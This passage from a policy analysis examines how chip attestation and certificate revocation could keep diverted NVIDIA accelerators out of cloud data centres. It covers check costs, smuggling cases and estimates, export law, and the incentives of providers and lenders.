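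For such sites, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which stores revocation answers and reference values on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as a product for very large deployments and isolated networks, available by agreement with NVIDIA. Trust Outpost would keep a data centre running through an outage, but a new revocation would take effect there only after the stored answers were updated.

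### The cost for 10,000 accelerators

A hypothetical provider with 10,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. The calculation below rests on these assumptions:

- Attesting one accelerator takes 30 seconds, in line with the normal running time that the GPU cloud gives its customers. The eight chips in a server take turns, and the whole server sits idle in the meantime.
- Each chip needs up to five OCSP queries, one for each certificate in its chain.
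- An accelerator rents for $2 an hour.
- An OCSP answer remains valid for 24 hours, as in the sample that NVIDIA published in September 2024. That sample appears to concern a certificate for firmware reference values, so the period for device certificates could differ.

Each server then takes four minutes. Checking the whole fleet would take about 83 hours one server at a time, or 100 minutes with 50 servers at a time. Either way, a full round would use about 667 accelerator-hours, or 0.28% of the fleet's daily capacity. The lost rent would be about $1,300, or less if the provider ran the checks between customers.

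A full round would involve up to 50,000 queries. If the provider attested all the servers at once, NVIDIA would receive more than 200 queries a second for four minutes, which could well exceed a rate limit. If the provider spread the round over a day, NVIDIA would receive fewer than one a second.

Most of those queries would be repeats, because many chips share the certificates higher in the chain. If only the device's own certificate needed a separate query, and the provider stored the answers for the shared certificates, the number would fall to a little over 10,000. Checking the certificates behind firmware and drivers would add some queries, but those certificates are the same for every chip that runs the same versions.

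Storing answers reduces the number of queries but delays the discovery of a revocation. The software in NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* can keep an answer for a period that the provider chooses or until the answer's next update is due, whichever comes first. Suppose that a provider checks daily and keeps answers for 24 hours. If NVIDIA signs a "good" answer at noon on Monday and revokes the chip a minute later, a check just before noon on Tuesday can still use the stored answer. The provider would then discover the revocation just before noon on Wednesday, almost 48 hours after it happened.

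In general, the longest delay is the time between checks plus the life of a stored answer.

| Time between checks | Longest delay with a fresh answer each time | Longest delay with answers stored for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 25 hours |
| 1 day | 1 day | 2 days |
| 1 week | 7 days | 8 days |
| 90 days (only between customers) | 90 days | 91 days |

Hourly checks with stored answers are slightly worse than daily checks with fresh ones, so a provider that wants to react faster should first store answers for less time. It should also include a random number in each query, because some OCSP services sign their answers in advance and could otherwise return one that is hours old.

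These figures cover only the time until the provider finds out. A three-day grace period during an outage could add three days, and letting a customer finish a 30-day rental before removing the chip could add a month. Since daily queries use few resources and no accelerator time, what a provider does after a "revoked" answer will probably matter more than how often it checks. The figures also count only from when NVIDIA revokes the certificate, which could be long after someone diverted the chip.

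### What the answer leaves open

An attestation reply proves that a chip with a valid key signed the provider's random number, but doesn't on its own prove that the chip is in the server being tested. Someone who controls the software between the checker and the chip might be able to get the reply from an unrevoked chip elsewhere. Intel notes that trust in a protected GPU depends on the server's processor, which has to establish that trust and manage the secure connection to the GPU. When the GPU isn't in protected mode, the server's software can interfere more easily.

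A provider that wants honest results from its own servers can mostly ignore this risk. It is greater for a colocation landlord or a government inspector who relies on replies from someone else's machines. Either could visit the building, choose servers at random and check for duplicate certificates across sites, but that is slower and more expensive than reading a report.

The provider may also learn that a chip is revoked without learning why. When NVIDIA's remote service returns an error code, such as the one for a revoked certificate, the rest of the result is empty. The provider could quarantine the chip, but it could not tell customers who had used the chip whether their data were at risk.

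Finally, the queries give NVIDIA information about the provider. NVIDIA says its remote attestation service collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. It says it uses the data to run the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting, and deletes them when it no longer needs them for those purposes. If a provider with 10,000 accelerators checked them regularly, NVIDIA could learn roughly how many it was running and on which networks. If the provider attested each chip between customers, NVIDIA might also get some idea from the timing of how busy the provider was. Some providers may not want to share this because NVIDIA runs its own cloud business, DGX Cloud.

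The same data could help NVIDIA spot diverted chips. It is unclear from NVIDIA's notice whether "security" covers export enforcement, and a provider might reasonably ask before signing up.

A provider can reduce what NVIDIA learns by sending all its queries through one server and storing the answers. It could also pass the signed answers on to customers who want to do their own checks. Websites do something similar, called stapling, when they fetch their own certificate status and deliver it to visitors. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends stapling partly because visitors' devices then reveal nothing to the status server. But the provider still has to identify each device certificate to NVIDIA at some point, and a provider that suspects its chips were smuggled has good reason not to.

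## How diverted accelerators are found and where they end up

A provider that checks its whole fleet every day will still miss a smuggled accelerator if nobody has reported it. Checks also won't catch a revoked chip that never reaches a company that runs them.

Chips are easy to lose track of because so many firms can handle them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the usual sales chain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Some customers buy directly from NVIDIA, some from server builders such as Super Micro or Dell, and others from resellers. The resellers, most of them small firms scattered around the world, get their stock from a few large distributors. NVIDIA and the server builders aren't liable for what happens after a resale unless they know the reseller plans to divert the chips, but they aren't allowed to ignore warning signs to avoid knowing.

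The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* cites a source familiar with the trade who says smugglers often send shipments through several countries and front companies, with doctored export papers. In *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the US Department of Justice alleges that three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand.

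### Documents, inspections and dummy servers

Avellar and Grunewald grade six ways of checking where an exported chip is. The grades are broad and give little indication of how many diversions each method would catch.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Sellers can forge papers or hide behind other companies |
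| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Expensive, and owners can stage equipment |
| Remote inspection by fixed camera | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Owners can fake the video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Owners can fake the video |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a registry of owners |
| Timing a chip's reply | High | Not invasive | Cannot see chips in transit or storage |

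An auditor can trace a sample of chips from the maker to the final building by comparing the export licence with invoices, shipping records and the warehouse's intake log. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

An inspector who visits a building can compare the serial numbers there with the ones on record. But BIS's records show how many chips an exporter has shipped over time, not how many should be in a particular building today. BIS is also short of staff and money for visits abroad.

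In the best-known case of alleged smuggling, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers to China, as the US Department of Justice announced in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which went on to China in unmarked boxes. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors also say the smugglers fooled an inspection.

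Prosecutors say two brokers filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. They allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. Avellar and Grunewald add that, according to prosecutors, one defendant impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

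One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive. No trial has tested the allegations against Liaw or Chang, and prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, and that its home affairs ministry has complained of limited cooperation from Super Micro, which the company disputes.

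Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors screen by serial number first, then confirm by switching on a chip and requesting an attestation, which requires it to sign a random number with an NVIDIA key. A dummy server with a real serial number can't produce that signature, so even a few such tests would probably have exposed a warehouse full of dummies.

Random return requests would let BIS check chips without a site visit. BIS would name a chip by its serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner who was supposed to have the chip in Kuala Lumpur would find that hard to do if it was in Shenzhen. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. BIS would first need a reliable list of who owns which chips.

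Some diversions are discovered because someone reports them. Morgan Lewis' *China-Linked AI Chip Smuggling Network* (2025) describes a case, unsealed in late 2025, in which an employee of a US logistics company raised the alarm and the government placed an undercover agent in the warehouse to watch the unpacking.

If investigators in a big criminal case know which servers went to China, the server builder's records should show which GPUs were inside, and NVIDIA could then look up the GPUs' keys. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report from a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the Super Micro case involved roughly 80,000 chips. NVIDIA could presumably revoke them all in one batch.

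But the batch would come late, since prosecutors announced their charges about ten months after the shipments of spring 2025, and Sun pleaded guilty about seven months after that. Epoch AI notes that BIS had stopped Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company well before the charges became public. Investigators might not want a maker to revoke chips during that period, because that could warn the suspects. If the maker waited for a conviction, the chips would have been in use for well over a year.

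### Timing a chip's reply

Location checks could give an earlier warning by timing how long a chip's signed reply takes to reach a server at a known place (a landmark) after the server sends a request. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km, which is consistent with a data centre in southern Malaysia. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

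The measured delay includes the time a chip takes to compute its signature, so the chip may be much closer than the delay suggests. An owner can slow the reply further, but that only makes the chip look more distant. A faster reply is more useful to a smuggler. Internet traffic usually takes detours, and if the operator of the landmarks assumes a normal amount of detour, a chip on a fast private line will look closer than it is. The operator can avoid this error by relying only on the physical limit on signal speed, but this leaves a larger area where the chip could be. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that someone could take over a landmark and falsify its measurements. They recommend a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries and a registry of where each chip should be.

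The cost looks low. Using earlier figures from Brass and Aarne, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The top of that range is 0.5% of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case. Developers have already built a basic version for the H100.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence combines this kind of timing with data from the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It is a light program that runs on the customer's server, not inside the chip. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes it mainly as a way for customers to produce evidence for audits and inspections, not as an automatic alarm that lets NVIDIA catch smugglers on its own.

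Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, TechRadar reports. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had computing power equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even if every GPU the tool covers were a B200, which is about two and a half times as powerful as an H100, they would make up only around 1% of that total.

A chip can respond to a landmark only when it is powered on and connected. A smuggler who moves chips from a warehouse to China before anyone installs them will leave no location reading, and the buyer has no reason to connect them to a landmark afterwards. The check would therefore mostly reveal chips that had never responded or had stopped responding. Some of those would be in China, but others would be spares, broken chips or machines on isolated networks. At the replacement rate in the study above, an honest provider with 100,000 accelerators would take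 about 450 out of service each year because of faults alone. A maker that revoked every unresponsive chip would revoke many that had not been diverted, so someone would have to ask the owner before revoking one.

### What the Chip Security Act would add

The Chip Security Act would legally require some of these checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them.

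That term is broad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements (also called attestations, but unrelated to a chip's signed reply) and location signals from the chips. The Commerce Department would choose among these, so the law would not guarantee that chips report their location. Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act calls for "periodic" audits when it should require random ones. This is a good objection because owners who know the date of an audit can prepare for it, as the brokers in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

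The bill would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. These reports would be a natural starting point for a revocation list, although a suspicion is much weaker evidence than a conviction.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could track chips. Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm it.

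The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed agreed in early December to put it in the final package. Congress had not yet passed that package, though it has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

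If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the Commerce Department could take until December 2027 to impose the requirement. The committee's version applies to chips that companies export or transfer, so it would do little about chips already in China.

### How many chips

Nobody has counted the diverted chips directly. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about a third of China's total. It represents about 466,000 chips, because many of them were more powerful than an H100.

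Epoch AI combined two methods to reach its estimate. In the first, it added up the cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors and journalists had described, which came to about 157,000 chips. It lowered this number because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. The resulting middle estimate was equivalent to 530,000 H100s.

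For the second method, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each sold in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass the open market. The middle estimate was higher, at 700,000. Annual sales by a typical seller were very uncertain, with a possible range of about 200 to 12,000 chips.

Epoch AI compares its own figures with two overlapping ranges, one from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) and one from Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology. All ranges below are 90% ranges.

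| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate (chips) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

The estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for the seller side.

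The most important number for revocation is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, not smuggling.

The Super Micro case and the Megaspeed case, which is unproven, account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known or suspected smuggling. Without them, the list would contain fewer than 30,000 chips, so a chip maker would have few to revoke.

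Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or similar Blackwell models. This mix favours revocation, because providers can check Blackwell chips more easily than Hopper chips.

### Who runs them

There is much less evidence on who uses diverted chips. Epoch AI's seller-side evidence comes from contracts, photographs and interviews with traders, not from the final users. There is no public estimate of how many diverted chips are in Chinese companies' own clusters, in Chinese clouds that rent to others, or in clouds elsewhere.

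Some buyers clearly want chips for their own use. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach users in China, including direct purchase by universities and research institutions. Epoch AI's list includes a $120 million order that a broker arranged for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. In a Houston case over a plan to smuggle about 7,000 chips, court documents name the Chinese company that wanted many of them, according to The Wire China. Two defendants in that case have pleaded not guilty.

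Other chips go to businesses that supply computing power. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* found that in May 2025 several Chinese distributors began selling B200s to suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese AI groups. An older article by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said several clouds and marketplaces in China offered H100s that "bad actors" had re-exported. Neither article reports how many of the chips were for rent.

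Refusal by cloud providers would not affect chips that Chinese companies run in their own buildings, and Chinese cloud providers have little reason to take part. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and a provider that had bought smuggled chips would gain nothing by following an American revocation list.

The remaining possibility is clouds in other countries, which the estimates don't cover. Epoch AI counts only chips that physically entered China. It excludes lawful chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it does not try to count chips that were diverted to the wrong user in Malaysia or Thailand and stayed there. Provider refusal might work best against this last group, but its size is unknown.

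### The share that refusal could reach

Almost none of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate are likely to be in a data centre whose operator would check for revocation. Refusal could affect them only if they left China again, for instance if their owners upgraded and sold the old machines abroad. There is little sign of such a trade so far. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. While that premium lasts, smugglers have little reason to offer chips to a cloud in Singapore and would lose little if foreign clouds refused them.

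If investigators eventually identified a quarter of the 466,000 chips, makers revoked all of those, and one in twenty of the revoked chips later reached a provider that checks, providers would refuse about 5,800 chips, or 1.25% of the total. With Epoch AI's most optimistic detection rate of 80%, they would refuse about 18,600, or 4%. The one-in-twenty figure is an assumption with no data behind it, and it may be too high for chips already running in China.

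The share could be much higher among diverted chips that stay outside China, because some of them may already be for rent. It could also rise if prices in China fell and owners of older smuggled chips looked for buyers abroad. Nobody has published a figure for either group.

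## What a provider gains and loses by refusing

Most diverted accelerators will never reach a provider that checks. A provider that finds a revoked chip must either refuse it and lose the rent or host it and take a legal and commercial risk. This trade-off differs for hyperscalers, neoclouds and small operators.

A hyperscaler that buys directly from NVIDIA has the easiest decision. Its chips have had no earlier owner, so a revocation probably means a leaked key or a mistake, and it can ask NVIDIA for a replacement. A few idle accelerators cost it almost nothing, but a quarrel with NVIDIA over supply could be very expensive. It would probably agree to refuse revoked chips, but it would rarely find a smuggled one.

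A neocloud financed by debt can afford to lose less income. Suppose the neocloud with 1,000 H100s earns 1.25 times its loan payments. If the 40 revoked chips sit together in five servers and it switches those servers off, its income falls by 4%, to 1.20 times the payments. If the chips are scattered across 40 servers and it idles all 320 accelerators in them, its income falls to 0.85 times the payments and no longer covers them.

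A neocloud that refuses revoked chips also competes with companies that don't check for them. If it can rent out only 960 of its 1,000 chips, it has to charge about 4% more for each one to earn the same revenue. It may also have promised a customer a full cluster. NVIDIA rents capacity from smaller clouds and requires them to let it request a replacement server when a machine's health falls below a set level. A neocloud that keeps spare servers for this purpose could also use them to cover revoked chips, but they earn no revenue while idle.

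But large customers' demands can make it easier for a provider to refuse revoked chips. NVIDIA requires neoclouds that want its business to use signed firmware that each machine attests at start-up, and to have a way to look up a serial number or other stable identifier for each GPU. These neoclouds therefore have to build much of what they would need to check for revoked chips.

A small operator might buy 16 used H100s from a broker. It has no account with NVIDIA to lose, and its customers may never ask for proof. If two of the chips are revoked, refusing to host them means losing an eighth of its stock, and the broker may not give a refund. Such an operator is the most likely of the three to own a diverted accelerator and has the weakest commercial reasons to refuse it, so its main reason to refuse is the law.

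### General Prohibition Ten

BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability* lists ten prohibitions in US export law. The tenth, which has no licence exceptions, bars anyone from selling, transferring, financing, buying, storing, using, lending, transporting or otherwise servicing an item covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it.

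The prohibition applies regardless of who broke the rules. A neocloud that bought smuggled H100s in good faith has not violated it, but may not keep renting them out once it learns of the smuggling. The prohibition also applies to chips abroad, so a provider in Malaysia or Germany is no safer than one in Texas.

The list of banned activities is broad enough to cover some ways of refusing. A neocloud that knows its 40 chips were smuggled can't just keep them unused, because that is storing them. Sending them back to the broker would be a transfer, and selling them to someone who doesn't check would clearly violate the ban.

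BIS's *Part 764* lets anyone notify BIS of a violation and ask permission to do what the prohibition would otherwise forbid. If BIS agrees, the neocloud could lawfully store the chips, return them or even keep renting them. If the chips' unlawful export has been disclosed, the neocloud only has to notify BIS to send them back to the United States.

A company that ignores the prohibition risks a civil fine, forfeiture of any goods the government seizes, and an order denying it export privileges. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A denial order could be worse than a fine for a neocloud, because it can cut off the company's access to American chips.

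Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* warns that enforcement risk now extends to data-centre operators and financial institutions as well as makers and exporters. The law firm's main examples are smuggling rings and companies that exported goods or technology themselves, so they provide little evidence of how BIS would treat a host that bought its chips from someone else. But Congress has raised BIS's 2026 budget by 23%, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement.

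### When a revocation becomes knowledge

"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something has happened, as well as certainty. BIS infers such awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts. NYU Compliance and Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a BIS settlement that depended on what an exporter had reason to know, and calls this an escalation in how BIS uses the definition.

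NVIDIA currently revokes certificates for security reasons, so a "revoked" result is weak evidence of an export violation. The result is more suspicious if the chip is used and its previous owner has stopped answering email. Even then, the neocloud would have grounds to investigate, but would not yet be aware of a high probability of a violation.

A published list of diverted chips would change this, and BIS has already published one for aircraft. In March 2022, BIS named planes that had apparently flown into Russia unlawfully and told the public that any servicing of them required authorisation (*Commerce Identifies Aircraft Exported to Russia In Apparent Violation*, 2022). Lichtenbaum (2025) explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that the list gave the whole industry knowledge at once, so any company that serviced a named plane met both conditions for a violation.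 Before that, BIS had mostly applied the prohibition to companies that reported their own unlawful exports.

Similarly, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) says that three of Huawei's Ascend chips were probably designed or produced in breach of US rules, and warns that merely using them could bring penalties. Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* adds that foreign companies that use them, especially to train AI models, may risk losing export licences or being added to the Entity List.

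The aircraft list is the better model for diverted accelerators. BIS could treat whole Huawei models as suspect because it thought they were all tainted, but nearly all H100s are lawful, so a list would have to identify individual chips. If BIS published such a list, a provider that hosted a listed chip would have little defence. A list published by NVIDIA would probably carry less legal weight, but a provider would still struggle to explain why it had ignored an entry marked "diverted".

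A listed chip might also lose technical support. Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, reports that BIS officials regard software updates for computers with the Huawei chips as servicing if the software supports the use of the chip. He finds the legal basis for this unclear. If BIS took the same view of smuggled H100s, NVIDIA could not knowingly provide new drivers for them, and a repair shop could not knowingly fix them.

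### Why a provider might prefer not to look

Liability depends on knowledge, so a neocloud that learns that a chip has been revoked and keeps renting it out is in a worse legal position than one that never checked. Checking also leaves a record with NVIDIA. A neocloud with doubts about its chips may therefore feel safer not checking.

BIS tells companies not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that reaches them in the normal course of business. A policy of avoiding bad news won't protect them from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. But under the same guidance, exporters have no duty to verify a customer's statements unless there are red flags, meaning circumstances that should arouse suspicion.

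How this applies to a host depends on what the host has done. A provider that runs NVIDIA's tools but blocks the revocation query has clearly taken a step to avoid learning the answer. A provider whose Hopper chips run in ordinary mode, where they can't readily attest, could say that it never blocked a check. The neocloud that bought from the broker falls between the two, because the previous owner's silence is a red flag and attestation is an obvious way to investigate it.

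The guidance also has limited force. BIS wrote it mainly for exporters and states that it doesn't change or interpret the regulations. A prosecutor would have to rely on the definition of knowledge, and wilful avoidance is hard to prove against a company that never installed something.

A provider can find it difficult to remain ignorant, though. BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, so the company may count as knowing once a single engineer reads "revoked" in a log. The same would apply if a customer attested a rented GPU and reported the result to the support desk.

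The rule against self-blinding works fairly well against providers that block information about whether an accelerator has been revoked, but poorly against those that never check. It would cover more cases if checking became standard in the industry, because a provider that skipped the check would then have to explain why.

### Pricing the 40 revoked chips

The prices here are round numbers assumed for the hypothetical neocloud. The neocloud paid $15,000 for each used H100 and rents it out at $2 an hour, with a customer for 80% of the hours. Switching a chip off saves an average of 10 cents an hour in electricity. After subtracting that electricity, each chip earns an average of $1.50 an hour. Each chip has two years of useful life left.

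If the neocloud leaves the 40 revoked chips idle for those two years, it loses about $1.05 million in rent. The $600,000 it paid for the chips is not an additional loss, because it has already spent that money and would have recovered it from the same rent.

If the neocloud keeps renting out the chips, it earns the $1.05 million unless somebody finds out. Suppose discovery would come after one year. The neocloud would then lose the second year's rent, about $526,000, plus the cost of discovery, which includes fines, lawyers and lost business. Refusal pays if the probability of discovery is higher than:

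$1.05 million ÷ (cost of discovery + $0.53 million)

Wrongful revocations raise that threshold. The neocloud can't tell which of the 40 chips were diverted, so it has to idle them all, but discovery would cost it money only on the diverted ones. The table is based on the assumption that the loss on discovery is proportional to the number of diverted chips. If half the revocations are wrongful, for example, discovery costs half as much and has to be twice as likely before refusal pays.

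| Cost of discovery if all 40 were diverted | No revocations wrongful | A quarter wrongful | Half wrongful | Five in six wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| $1.5 million | 52% | 69% | Never pays | Never pays |
| $5.8 million | 17% | 22% | 33% | Nearly 100% |
| $20 million | 5% | 7% | 10% | 31% |
| $140 million | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.5% |

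Three of these amounts come from real settlements and give a rough sense of scale. Morrison Foerster reports that a European company paid $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had unlawfully transferred semiconductor manufacturing items, and that a US chip-design software company paid a $95 million penalty and forfeited $45 million. NYU Compliance and Enforcement mentions a $5.8 million settlement. The $20 million row could represent a neocloud that loses access to new chips and must turn away customers.

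A fine for 40 chips might well fall near the bottom of that range. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, as reproduced on the trade regulation website CustomsMobile, the value of a transaction involving leased goods is generally the value of the lease. If BIS applied this to cloud rental, the transaction value would be the two years' gross rent, about $1.12 million. With a fine of that size and no other costs, refusing would pay only if the chance of discovery was above 64%.

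Fines alone may not persuade a neocloud to refuse revoked chips if it thinks it will probably get away with hosting them. The threat of losing its supply of new chips is much stronger. Wrongful revocations also weaken that threat less, because NVIDIA might cut off a customer over one smuggled chip as readily as over 40.

Server layout makes a smaller difference. If the revoked chips are scattered and the neocloud has to idle the other 280 accelerators for four weeks while engineers move chips around, it loses another $282,000. That raises the break-even probability from 17% to 20%, assuming a discovery cost of $5.8 million and no wrongful revocations.

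The calculation changes if the neocloud hasn't already checked its chips, but expects about 40 to be diverted, with a 20% chance of discovery. If BIS accepts that it didn't know, the neocloud loses only the second year's rent if discovered, an expected loss of about $105,000. Checking and then refusing would cost $1.05 million. With a discovery cost of $5.8 million, checking is cheaper only if the chance that BIS would treat the neocloud's ignorance as wilful is at least 82%. With a discovery cost of $20 million, that threshold falls to 24%.

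A right to return revoked chips would change the result more than most fines would. If the broker refunds the $600,000, and the neocloud can buy 40 replacements at the same price and have them running within eight weeks, refusing costs it about $81,000 in lost rent. Checking is then cheaper than staying ignorant, even if BIS never punishes ignorance. It is best to check before paying, because the neocloud can then decline the chips and won't need BIS's permission to store or return them. A small operator that can't negotiate a right of return could at least insist on checking before it pays.

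### What a wrongful revocation costs

On the same assumptions, a wrongly revoked chip costs its owner about $1,080 for every 30 days it sits idle. For a provider with 100,000 accelerators, 50 wrongful revocations would cost $54,000 if the maker corrected them within 30 days and about $1.3 million if it never did. Either amount is small for a company whose chips bring in $1.3 billion a year, so a large provider could afford a fairly high error rate if appeals were quick.

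Automatic refusal is risky because one mistake can affect many chips at once. If NVIDIA wrongly revoked an intermediate certificate that covered all 1,000 of the neocloud's H100s, the neocloud would lose $36,000 a day and have no rent to pay its lender. A sensible provider would set a limit, perhaps 1% of its fleet in a day, above which its software stops removing machines and a person calls NVIDIA.

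A provider may also lose customers over a mistake. Some would leave if the provider took days to tell them whether their data were at risk.

Descartes' *Commerce Department Updates List Of Aircraft Exported To Russia* reports an update in which BIS added 73 aircraft and removed 12, which is some precedent for correcting a public list. BIS removed those 12 because it had authorised their return to owners in partner countries, so they don't show how quickly it would correct an error. An idle accelerator loses money every day, as a grounded plane does, so a provider would want a deadline for appeals and some promise of compensation before it agreed to refuse chips automatically.

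### Lenders and insurers

A lender that accepts accelerators as collateral expects to seize and sell them if the borrower stops paying. If the lender learns that they were diverted, it can't sell them without BIS's permission, so the collateral could be nearly worthless when the borrower defaults.

Lenders face legal risk of their own, since General Prohibition Ten covers financing. BIS (2024) advised financial institutions to screen customers when they sign up and afterwards, ask some of them to certify that they follow the export rules, and investigate red flags. According to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance*, the guidance was apparently the first time BIS had formally indicated that banks, including foreign ones, could face enforcement for violating the export rules directly.

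After the remote access rule came out, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advised lenders to data centres to add export checks to their underwriting. It also suggested expanding the related promises borrowers must make and the events that count as a default. The law firm is mostly concerned with who uses the computing power, but a lender could easily require attestation of every chip as well.

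Such a requirement would work best before the loan, when the borrower can still reject the chips. After the loan it could backfire. If a revoked chip counts as a default, a neocloud that finds 40 of them has a strong reason to hide the result from its lender. It would have less reason to lie if the loan agreement gave it 90 days to replace revoked chips and made only concealment a default.

A revoked chip still runs normally, so insurance against physical damage might not cover the lost rent. The provider would need specific cover for wrongful revocation. An insurer that sold such cover would want the provider to check every chip before buying it, because otherwise the provider could buy suspiciously cheap chips and claim for them later.

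### Whether neoclouds could run the checks

The best recent evidence on neoclouds' technical competence is discouraging. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests that SemiAnalysis ran between April and July 2026 on 32 clusters from 25 providers. SemiAnalysis found outdated software, weak separation between customers, and machines that providers passed from one customer to the next without wiping and reinstalling them.

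At one provider, all the software installed on the cluster was at least two years out of date, and the testers could run their own code in another customer's space (a second account they also controlled). Another provider had left out a security key, and blamed the rush to get the machines ready for the test. Even Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, ran an NVIDIA driver below the recommended minimum version in one of the environments they tested.

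The weaknesses SemiAnalysis found would also make it harder for providers to detect revoked chips, although it did not test for that. A provider that hands machines straight from one customer to the next has no natural point at which to attest them. Old drivers can make lawful chips fail attestation, so a badly maintained fleet would produce more false alarms, and tired engineers might start to ignore them. The weaknesses may also be worse than the tests suggest, because SemiAnalysis could test only companies that gave it a cluster.

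The providers all fixed the problems SemiAnalysis found within the 90 days it gave them. When a provider was slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis told the provider's customers and investors, and Nanos and colleagues say this led to a good outcome every time. Many neoclouds could probably run a revocation check if somebody gave them a script and a deadline, but they seem less likely to keep running it for years unless a customer or lender asks to see the results.

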